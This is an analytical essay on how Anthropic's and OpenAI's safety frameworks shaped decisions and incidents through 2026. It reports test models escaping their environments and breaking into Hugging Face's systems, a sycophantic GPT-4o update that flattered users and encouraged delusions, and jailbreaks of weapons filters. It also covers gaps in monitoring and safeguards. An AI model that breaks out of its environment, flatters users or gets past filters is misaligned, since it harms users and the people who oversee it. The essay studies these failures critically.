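Eight days earlier, Anthropic had excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard covers. Vague wording doesn't explain that change, because the old text plainly covered employees who might steal a model without working for a state. Anthropic didn't point to new evidence about insiders either. It could have made the same argument in October 2024, when it decided which attackers the standard should cover.

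Anthropic argued that there were too few potential thieves to affect the biological risk much, but a single employee could give a stolen model to everyone by putting it online. Its argument that attackers were more likely to defeat the filters than steal the model is stronger. For the danger from AI research, it expected models to sabotage the company from within, which wouldn't require theft.

Anthropic was about to apply the standard, so the most convincing explanation for this change is that it wanted to avoid the burden of meeting the old version. But the narrower version may also have made it easier to introduce the protections early. If meeting the old version would have taken several more months, Anthropic would have had a stronger motive to decide that Opus 4 didn't need the standard.

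Later models remained in the "zone of ambiguity" between low and high biological risk. That ambiguity matters less once a company keeps the stronger safeguards in place regardless. Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve them, so the more important question is when a model needs even stronger safeguards.

Anthropic has defined that higher threshold in three ways. In March 2025, it covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of states with moderate resources. In February 2026, it covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as teams with expert support, to cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May 2026, a model meets the threshold only if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

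To explain the latest definition, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and help from people who have recently earned PhDs at leading universities. A model meets the definition if it lets this team design, produce and spread a weapon for which they would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon need only cause harm comparable to that of COVID-19. The next table shows how the two 2026 definitions would probably apply to invented cases.

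| What the model does for a well-funded team | Possible harm | Feb 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the time needed by a team that already has a leading specialist | Far worse than COVID-19 | Yes | No |
| Replaces the specialist in designing the weapon but not in producing or spreading it | Far worse than COVID-19 | Yes | No |
| Replaces the specialist throughout | About as bad as COVID-19 | No | Yes |
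| Replaces the specialist throughout | Far worse than COVID-19 | Yes | Yes |

The rewording therefore both loosened and tightened the threshold. It no longer covers help for teams that already have the rarest skills, who could be the most dangerous attackers, but it now covers weapons that would do only as much harm as a recent pandemic. Including those weapons seems sensible, since few people would call that much harm acceptable.

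"Significantly help" was vague enough to justify a change, because even a good search engine might help significantly. The new definition also measures the model's help against a world that has only the best AI of 2023. Without a fixed comparison, each new model might seem to add little to the one before, even if together they had made a weapon far easier to build. New knowledge may also have prompted the change, but Anthropic said only that it wanted to "better track the threat model of concern", without explaining what it had learned.

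Cost is a weaker explanation here than it was in May 2025, because crossing the threshold would now cost Anthropic less. If a model crosses it, Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to write policy recommendations about the most worrying threats. The expensive measure, security roughly at the second-highest level defined by RAND, is now a recommendation for the whole industry that Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone.

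### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having high cyber ability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level, but it was the first to pass all three of the company's cyber tests. In one test, it solved 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, up from 8 for its predecessor. Because OpenAI couldn't rule out the high level, it applied safeguards against misuse.

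OpenAI's framework also called for safeguards when the company used a model with high cyber ability on a large scale internally. These were meant to protect against misalignment, where a model deceives its developers or works against their intentions. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out these safeguards. This was also a legal accusation, because California's SB 53 had required companies to follow their published frameworks since January.

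OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model had high cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company said it was confident it had complied. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

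The framework's wording supports the critics. In its table of cyber risks, long-range autonomy appears in the column describing the risk, but the column of required safeguards calls for protection against misalignment without mentioning autonomy. Another part of the framework already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model combines long-range autonomy with a high ability in any tracked category. If OpenAI's interpretation were right, the separate requirement for cyber ability would add very little. An outside reader also interpreted the framework differently from OpenAI. Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) described cyber ability as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment.

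Still, OpenAI may be describing its original intention accurately. It clearly had the combination of cyber skill and autonomy in mind when it described the risk, and it could easily have forgotten to repeat the condition. But a company that discovers such a mistake should correct the rule before relying on its preferred interpretation. OpenAI announced its interpretation in the document that accompanied the model and promised to clarify the wording in a future version. Nine months later, it apparently still hadn't published one.

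OpenAI may have taken this position to avoid the stricter requirement, which it wasn't ready to meet. It monitored how staff used the model, but checked the activity only afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged that this wouldn't prevent harm well enough to meet the framework's standard for internal use. It cited no new evidence that high cyber ability was safer than it had thought, so new knowledge doesn't explain its position.

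OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the two abilities in opposite ways. When it couldn't rule out that the model had high cyber ability, it assumed the model did. It had no robust test for long-range autonomy either, but it concluded from substitute tests and expert judgement that the model lacked this ability. Some of its own results pointed the other way. OpenAI thought the network attacks suggested better "long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours.

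Companies have faced similar uncertainty in other decisions.

| Date | Model | Ability in doubt | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Helping people make CBRN weapons | Applied stronger safeguards |
| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High cyber ability | Applied safeguards against misuse |
| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Long-range autonomy | Judged that the model lacked it |
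| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Automating entry-level AI research | Judged the model below the threshold, but published a sabotage report |
| Aug 2026 | Astra | Critical cyber ability | Paused some work and added controls |

When in doubt, the companies acted cautiously about weapons and cyberattacks but were more lenient about work that the model might do on its own, though Anthropic was only partly so. One possible reason is that filters against misuse mostly affect customers, whereas controls on a company's own use of a model can slow its researchers. The companies may also have better tests for misuse. Five decisions are too few to tell which reason matters more.

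### Astra and the critical level

A model reaches OpenAI's critical level for cyber ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

After the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, several outside experts thought that OpenAI's models had already reached the critical level. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, that a plain reading of the definition supported this view. But Johnston conceded that the phrase "all severity levels" left room for dispute, because OpenAI might require a model to exploit even more serious flaws, such as one that gives an attacker control over the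 core of an operating system. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about whether the models had met the definition. It later designated Astra as the first model at the critical level, so it had evidently not classified the models behind the break-in as critical.

OpenAI moved much faster with Astra, which had no part in the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), after a few days of tests, staff decided on the night of 6 August that they couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the critical level. The company announced this the next day. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release.

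This was less than the framework required for a model that had definitely reached the critical level. In April 2025, OpenAI had promised that in that case it would "halt further development" until it had specified what safeguards and security would be good enough. Almost 16 months later, it was still working out the new requirements, and some training and testing of Astra continued under the stricter controls.

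OpenAI could reply that the duty to halt didn't yet apply, since it had only failed to rule out the critical level. It restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, then confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI says its new safety and security requirements were in place when the run restarted, which may well have satisfied the framework. The order of events still matters, because a company could avoid a full halt by leaving a model's status uncertain until its safeguards are ready.

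The break-in, not the threshold, first led OpenAI to stop the training. The company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some training for Astra. It held back larger runs for longer, and some smaller experiments were still waiting on 1 September. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release was some weeks late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that the company then took extra time to make sure the launch was safe.

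The finding about Astra led OpenAI to take further precautions. It extended its monitoring from training and tests to all of the model's work with tools, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold while staff moved them to more secure systems. The break-in and the threshold probably reinforced each other. It's hard to say whether OpenAI would have accepted the same delay if the break-in hadn't just embarrassed it.

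OpenAI's evidence for the final decision was strong, though it didn't fully match the definition. In tests led by experts, Astra took over a computer through a well-defended web browser. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to gain full control of it. Astra got full marks on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but staff worried that it might have seen the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. While taking it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

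A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, so OpenAI could have used the vague wording to argue that Astra fell short of the threshold. It chose the more cautious interpretation, even though this brought delays and extra security work. This is good evidence against redefinition under pressure, and staff learned something from the new test results and acted on it. But by then OpenAI had already done much of the security work, and refusing to designate Astra would have looked especially bad after the criticism in July.

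OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough and released the model within three weeks of the designation. It planned to limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers at first, then expand access for defensive work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the company acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate efforts to fix security flaws.

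Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards may stop some of the remaining 8.5%. But OpenAI's framework gives no pass mark for such tests, so outsiders can't tell whether the company would also have released a model that refused only 80%.

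## Incidents that the frameworks did not anticipate

OpenAI had a threshold to argue about when it assessed Astra, but it had none in April 2025, when it released a version of ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. The same questions apply to that episode, to the harm chatbots have done to users in distress, to the break-in at Hugging Face and to Anthropic's handling of cyberattacks. Did the company's framework list the danger? Who noticed it first, and how long did the company take to act? What did it change afterwards? Some of the evidence also bears on whether events would have gone differently without a framework, though that is a matter of judgement in each case.

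### The flattering update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT in early 2025. On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began rolling out an update that made it sycophantic, or too agreeable. It endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff could see a problem. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

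OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published at the end of that week, describes the checks the update had passed.

| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the update |
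| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and how much people used the model | Users liked it |
| Conversations with expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI's Model Spec included an instruction to avoid it, but there was no matching test that could stop a release. The company's research on emotional reliance on chatbots hadn't become part of the release process either.

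The trial with users was also flawed because it judged the model by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to the training signals. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test of approval, whatever its other faults. OpenAI thinks adding these ratings to training helped weaken an older signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Managers released the new version because its metrics were good, despite testers' unease, a decision OpenAI now says was wrong. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers were concerned about the model's tone and style. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against the release. Management approved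 it anyway because users of the new version came back more often.

If OpenAI's account is right, the testers sensed a problem they had no category for, which is fairly close to neglect of an unlisted risk. It's harder to blame a plan if the newspaper is right that the testers identified the danger correctly and were overruled for commercial reasons.

In its review, OpenAI admits that its process for reviewing a model's general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its process for the risks it tracked, which supports the neglect hypothesis under either account. Sycophancy could make testers uneasy but could not stop a release the way a tracked risk could. However, this evidence compares two kinds of risk at one point in time, so it doesn't show that OpenAI reviewed behaviour more carefully before it had a framework, or that bioweapons tests took time away from that review.

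Companies missed such problems before frameworks existed. In February 2023, seven months before Anthropic published the first framework, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. OpenAI would probably have released the flattering update even without a framework, since it would have had the same incentive to increase usage.

OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework earlier that month, but keeping it probably wouldn't have helped either. That category covered a model's ability to change people's beliefs, whereas a flattering model mostly leaves them as they are. OpenAI also ran the framework's tests only on models that might be at the frontier of ability, and this update changed the personality of a model that was nearly a year old.

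Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when the numbers looked good. Only weeks earlier, it had adopted a framework for catastrophic risks under which it tracks a danger only if it can measure it, and it had now found that it needed nearly the opposite rule for everyday behaviour.

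### Users in distress

Some people were forming intense attachments to ChatGPT even before the flattering update, which lasted less than a week. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) recounts that in March 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from users. These emails were the company's first warning, although the users who sent them didn't think anything was wrong. They said that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them.

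OpenAI's framework didn't list this danger, and its criteria tend to exclude gradual harms that the company could still correct. In its review of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI explained that people had only recently begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice on a large scale, and that this use hadn't been a primary focus. This is a good reason for omitting the danger from the 2023 framework, but a weaker one for omitting it from the April 2025 version, which came out after the emails.

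OpenAI was already testing how its models dealt with suicide and self-harm as part of its ordinary safety work. In August 2025, it acknowledged that its systems had sometimes failed in sensitive situations and said it was working to strengthen its safeguards in long conversations. In October, about seven months after the emails, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies that don't involve suicide to the standard tests for all future models.

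The company also published results for the 15 August and 3 October versions of its default model. The table shows OpenAI's figures for the share of test cases in which the model gave an acceptable answer.

| Subject | Already a standard test? | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who intend to harm themselves | Yes | 87% | 93% |
| Emotional reliance | No | 51% | 98% |
| Other mental health emergencies | No | 27% | 93% |

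In August, the model did far better on the subject OpenAI had long been testing than on the two it hadn't. Seven weeks later, its failure rate on other mental health emergencies had fallen from 73% to 7%. This suggests that OpenAI could have fixed much of the problem earlier if the tests had existed.

But some test sets are harder than others, so the gap in August may partly reflect which cases OpenAI chose. OpenAI created the two new sets for the October launch, and a company that develops a test and a model together may get an inflated score. OpenAI also warns that the failure rates don't represent ordinary use.

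OpenAI could extend these standard safety tests without changing its framework, so the results don't show that the framework caused the neglect. They do suggest that having a standing test for a danger leads a company to put more effort into it. If so, dangers without a test will tend to get less effort, but a company can correct that fairly quickly by adding one.

By then, some families believed that the company had acted too late. On 6 November 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project and another legal group filed seven cases in California on behalf of people who had suffered delusions after using GPT-4o and relatives of users who had died by suicide. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue, accusing the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led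 Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). That month, New York subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that investigators wanted details about sycophancy and about how ChatGPT treats children and older people.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about the safety of harmful products. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. They also cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they argue that the harms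 were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people about how well it tested ChatGPT.

OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and would keep working with experts to improve them. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the company also offered to work with the states on industry-wide policies. The allegations may all concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. But in October the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of those protections didn't work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product.

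These are allegations, and the states have an interest in making the company look reckless. But if Florida is right about suppressed warnings, plan lock-in is a poor explanation for the episode, because managers who suppress a warning have noticed the danger. A company that earns more when people talk to its chatbot for longer has a motive to tolerate users' dependence on the chatbot, whether or not the company has a safety plan for bioweapons.

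Without a threshold for emotional reliance, worried employees had no commitment to cite, but the courts could supply a substitute. Texas sued OpenAI on 23 October and wants the company to get approval for new models from a court-appointed expert (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*).

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Cyberattacks, unlike flattery or emotional reliance, had been on OpenAI's list of risks since its first framework. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated at the high level for cyber ability. The other, an unreleased research model, carried out most of the attack.

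The dates below come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI saw models under test reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff looked into it and let the evaluation continue |
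| 8 July | The main part of the attack began |
| 11–13 July | The attack reached its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to ask whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised another alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own models were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced this publicly |

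OpenAI's staff saw the first signs about six weeks before the attack, and the June alert gave them another chance 11 days before it. Yet Hugging Face discovered the break-in first, and OpenAI learned of its own part in it only a week after the attack peaked. OpenAI admits that some of the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

This delay looks more like persistence with an undermined plan than neglect of an unlisted risk, since staff received evidence that their test environment wasn't secure and kept using it. It's less clear why. They may have expected suspicious activity during a hacking test and so taken an alert as a sign that the test was going to plan, as Weick and Sutcliffe would predict. The staff on call may also not have known what the other team had seen in May.

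The framework did affect where OpenAI put its safeguards. OpenAI generally requires safeguards before release for a model at the high level. They must also reduce the risk during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model, but only at the critical level. Apart from the disputed rule on large-scale internal use, the framework mostly treats a model as becoming dangerous at release, whereas in this case the danger arose during testing.

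Safeguards make testing harder because they can hide what a model is able to do. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation. That is sensible if the test environment is secure, but it means a company may be running its most capable models with the least protection when it knows least about them.

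Monitoring could have compensated for this, because it lets staff watch a model without restricting it. But OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on models in use inside the company and on its most advanced training runs. It considered these activities the riskiest because they could combine strong abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. An evaluation in which an advanced model practises hacking has much the same features, so OpenAI's reasoning applied to it too.

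European law has a similar gap. Companies must report serious incidents involving the most capable models, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that this duty begins only when a model goes on the market. The research model behind most of the attack was never put on the market.

OpenAI seems to have had the means to prevent the break-in. It ran tests afterwards and believes that the safeguards in its products at the time would have been enough. CyberScoop reports that in some of these tests, running the models with ChatGPT's instructions and software reduced their tendency to break into systems more than a hundredfold. An automated reviewer would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, so independent tests would be more convincing. But if OpenAI is right, its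 customers' use of the models had stronger safeguards than its own use did.

Critics think that OpenAI might have been better prepared if it had read its framework more strictly. In February, OpenAI argued that the framework didn't require certain safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex because the model lacked long-range autonomy. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that the models in the July incident clearly had that autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI could answer that an evaluation isn't the kind of large-scale internal use the framework covers. Even so, these critics are saying that OpenAI should have followed its plan more closely, which is the reverse of lock-in.

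OpenAI would probably have run the same kind of test without any framework, since customers want models that can find security flaws. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. Anthropic's framework had no threshold for cyberattacks and OpenAI's did, so having a threshold can't explain why both companies had this problem. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced its discovery after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI's accident may have prompted Anthropic's staff to look for similar incidents.

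OpenAI changed course quickly once the facts were public. It immediately stopped research in which advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, then examined each project before letting it resume. By 18 August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools. If the monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it now pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

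Under this rule, the June evaluation would have stopped unless staff could show that nothing was wrong. Instead, it continued because nobody on call saw enough reason to stop it. The rule also lets staff act on symptoms, as US nuclear operators have done since Three Mile Island, without first deciding which listed danger the behaviour belongs to.

OpenAI concluded that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It told reporters that the changes weren't simply a reaction to the break-in but part of a general tightening as models improve. That may be true, but staff had known since May that models were escaping their test environment, and the tightening came after July. The states that sued in October also cite the incident, and Iowa brought a separate claim over how OpenAI tests models that act on their own.

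### Anthropic's action on cyberattacks

Anthropic's policy never included cyberattacks as a formal category. Williams and Freund note that the old version placed them under "active assessment" and that the February 2026 rewrite removed even this mention. If companies look only for the dangers they have listed, one would expect Anthropic to have been slow to deal with cyberattacks.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic's staff noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Over about ten days, they worked out the scale of the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, and notified organisations that had been attacked. In November, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the tool against roughly 30 targets and had broken into a few of them.

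Anthropic went further in 2026 and restricted access to its Claude Mythos models. In November, it released one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but only organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did this months after removing cyberattacks from its policy. The restriction came at some commercial cost, since many customers would presumably pay for the less restricted version.

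These decisions are good evidence against the strongest form of the neglect hypothesis. Anthropic's staff themselves found a danger that the framework did not list, and the company limited a valuable product though it had not promised to.

These incidents are weaker evidence against a milder form of plan lock-in. The policy's mention of "active assessment" meant that cyberattacks were partly listed in 2025, and testers hired to look for other dangers may have helped to spot this one. Companies also have reasons unrelated to a framework to watch for cyberattacks. Attackers violate the terms of service and leave traces, and there is a profession dedicated to catching them. Emotional reliance on a chatbot does not trigger this kind of detection. Most of what the public knows about the espionage campaign also comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to publicise a success.

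Anthropic's staff caught customers misusing its models but seem to have missed, for a time, that its own models were breaking into real systems during evaluations. There was no threshold for cyberattacks in either case. The difference may be that one team was assigned to watch customers for signs of an attack, while the people running evaluations were mainly interested in the score.

### Whether the frameworks caused the delays

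A company with a harmful framework should respond faster to listed dangers than to others. The four cases don't follow that pattern.

| Case | Did the framework list the danger? | Who noticed first | Time from first sign to main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | No | OpenAI's testers | Less than a week after the rollout began |
| Users in distress | No | Users | About seven months |
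| Break-in at Hugging Face | Yes | A team at OpenAI | About eight weeks |
| Espionage with Claude Code | Partly | Anthropic's staff | About ten days |

How difficult or disruptive it was to act seems to explain the delays better. OpenAI could restore an old version of GPT-4o in a day, and Anthropic could ban an account almost at once. Retraining a model to recognise psychosis takes much longer, and stopping an evaluation holds up research. But this is only a plausible pattern, because there are just four cases and they differ in many other ways.

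Like the accident inquiries, these cases are a biased sample. They are well known because something went wrong or a company announced a success. If a tester persuaded managers to hold back an earlier model that flattered people, the public may never have heard about it. No one can count the biological attacks that didn't happen because a filter blocked the attacker's first question.

This bias can make a useful framework look bad. Suppose a company faces 20 serious dangers, ten of which a framework would list. Every danger that staff fail to catch becomes a public incident. The catch rates below are invented.

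| Situation | Listed dangers that become incidents | Unlisted dangers that become incidents | Unlisted share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No framework; staff catch 60% of both kinds | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Framework raises the rate for listed dangers to 90% and leaves the other unchanged | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Framework does the same, but neglect cuts the rate for unlisted dangers to 40% | 1 | 6 | 86% |

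In the second situation, the framework prevents three incidents and causes none, yet a critic could truthfully say that four out of five incidents involved dangers it had missed. That figure barely changes when the framework causes neglect, so one can't tell from a run of unlisted incidents whether a framework is harmless or harmful. One would also need to know how many unlisted dangers staff would have caught without it.

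Hindsight is a problem here too, because testers probably find something slightly odd about most new models, and people forget that unease when a model turns out well. The response to the 27 June alert is harder to excuse this way, because on-call staff had time to investigate and made a deliberate decision. Whether that decision was reasonable depends partly on how often such alerts are false alarms.

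Suppose that pausing an evaluation loses one day's work and a serious break-in does as much harm as losing 500 days' work. Pausing then makes sense if it would prevent a break-in more than once in 500 times. A team that sees such an alert twice a year should always pause, because even a century of false alarms would lose only 200 days. For a team that sees ten a day, that threshold would mean a break-in every 50 days, so if break-ins are much rarer, most of its alerts don't justify a pause. But someone who also knew what happened in late May should have taken the June alert more seriously than an isolated one. The failure may therefore have been in passing on information, as it was with Bert Dunn's warning before Three Mile Island.

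Even if a company missed a clear warning about a danger its framework didn't cover, the framework may not have contributed. Evidence that it did would include managers moving people from sycophancy research to bioweapons tests, or someone dismissing a concern because the framework didn't list it. The closest evidence in these cases is OpenAI's admission about its weaker process for reviewing behaviour, which doesn't show that the framework contributed.

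The link is easier to trace in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's framework did not require most safeguards for high-level models until release, and the company was least protected before then. But Anthropic and Meta had the same kind of accident under different frameworks, so all three companies may simply have shared the older assumption that a model is harmless until someone outside the company can use it.

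## What insiders and outside reviewers report

People who have worked under a framework can describe which tasks it made higher or lower priorities. Holden Karnofsky has given the fullest public account. He began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, joined full-time in January 2025 and led the February 2026 rewrite.

### What the old policy did to the work

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes one partial success. Anthropic's models became much harder to jailbreak, or trick into answering questions they should refuse, about chemical and biological weapons. He believes the company would not have got this far without something very like the policy. It was largely why researchers worked on the filters that block such questions, but the work also depended on other staff. Engineers had to build the filters into products and keep them cheap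 to run. Others dealt with customers whose innocent questions were blocked, decided who could have exemptions, and made sure that partners serving the models ran the same filters. These people had different managers and different ideas about what was dangerous, and a public goal gave them a shared reason to cooperate.

Anthropic's written report on these safeguards also helped discourage careless changes without forbidding sensible ones. When someone proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

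Karnofsky is less sure about security. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security work faster, which he thinks was good. But it also concentrated effort on protecting the model's weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave the company's computers. He worries that Anthropic therefore underinvested in "unsexy" security work, the many small improvements that protect against a wide range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what the policy's security standard required. Some thought Anthropic had to protect the weights even from skilled employees with authorised access, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower standard, which he thinks the company probably met even without the data limits.

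Karnofsky's account comes closer than any other public testimony to describing neglect caused by a framework. But he doesn't say whether the unglamorous work got less attention than it would have without the policy, or only less than it deserved. If security staff grew enough, both kinds of work could have received more attention.

The goals for more capable models had a worse effect. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the expected protections ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much. This work lacked the urgency of the earlier work. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste effort, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon. He concludes that a forcing function works best when the goal is ambitious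 but achievable.

### A reason not to declare a threshold crossed

The unreachable goals also affected how staff judged risk. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this pressure led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

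Such pressure can change a decision even if everyone is honest. Suppose a false alarm does harm F and missing a real crossing does harm M. To minimize expected harm, staff should declare a threshold crossed when they think the probability that it has been crossed is above F/(F + M). If a false alarm only brings some unnecessary filters, F might be 1 and M might be 4, so they should declare at 20%. If a declaration brings a long pause, F might be 36 with M still at 4, so they should wait until they are 90% sure. These figures are invented, but they show how the same test results could lead to opposite announcements.

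Karnofsky's remedy is to separate the assessment of risk from its consequences. Anthropic's new Risk Reports are supposed to describe the level of risk, whatever it is, without triggering a pause. A commenter called aysja argued that if staff felt pressure to understate a danger because of the consequences of admitting it, outsiders should doubt that the company can govern itself, and that removing those consequences leaves it free to release dangerous models. Karnofsky replied that he meant a psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, and not pressure from executives. The new arrangement removes only some of the consequences of candour, because customers, regulators and journalists will still react to a report that a model is dangerous.

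Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, so Anthropic kept the old policy for a year after the person advising on it concluded it needed replacing. He says the old policy was distorting work daily and wishes the change had come much faster. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic persisted with an undermined plan. It fits Staw's theory of escalation less well, because Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and one might have expected him to defend it longest. But he was not at Anthropic when it wrote its version, which may have made the policy easier for him to give up.

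He led the rewrite, which gives him a reason to make the old policy look bad, but he also helped invent the idea and so has a reason to credit it with some benefit. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so his family has a large stake in the company. His admissions about security and biased risk assessment deserve more weight than his defence of the new policy, because they embarrass Anthropic.

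### Evidence for the forcing function

Karnofsky explains how the policy produced better filters, which makes Anthropic's similar claim more believable, but he is not an independent source. He is also unsure that the result was worth the effort, and concedes that the researchers might have done something equally useful with their time.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, doubts that the filters achieved much. He estimated that about ten hours' work would get any model to answer a particular forbidden question. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, pointed out that Habryka's example involved a chemical weapon, which a footnote in the company's announcement had excluded from the extra protection. The team behind the example agreed. It later got past the biological filters too, with about 40 hours of work, and reported the flaw, which has since been fixed. The filters evidently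 made an attack harder but not impossible, and the footnote shows that the extra protection was narrow.

Anthropic believes other companies followed its example. It says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months"; OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. Some companies also built filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. The order of events fits the claim, but two other factors could also explain it. Governments were pressing companies to publish frameworks by May 2024, and every leading company's models were getting better at biology. An insider's account of why one of those companies built its filters when it did would be stronger evidence.

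### Whether the pause was a promise

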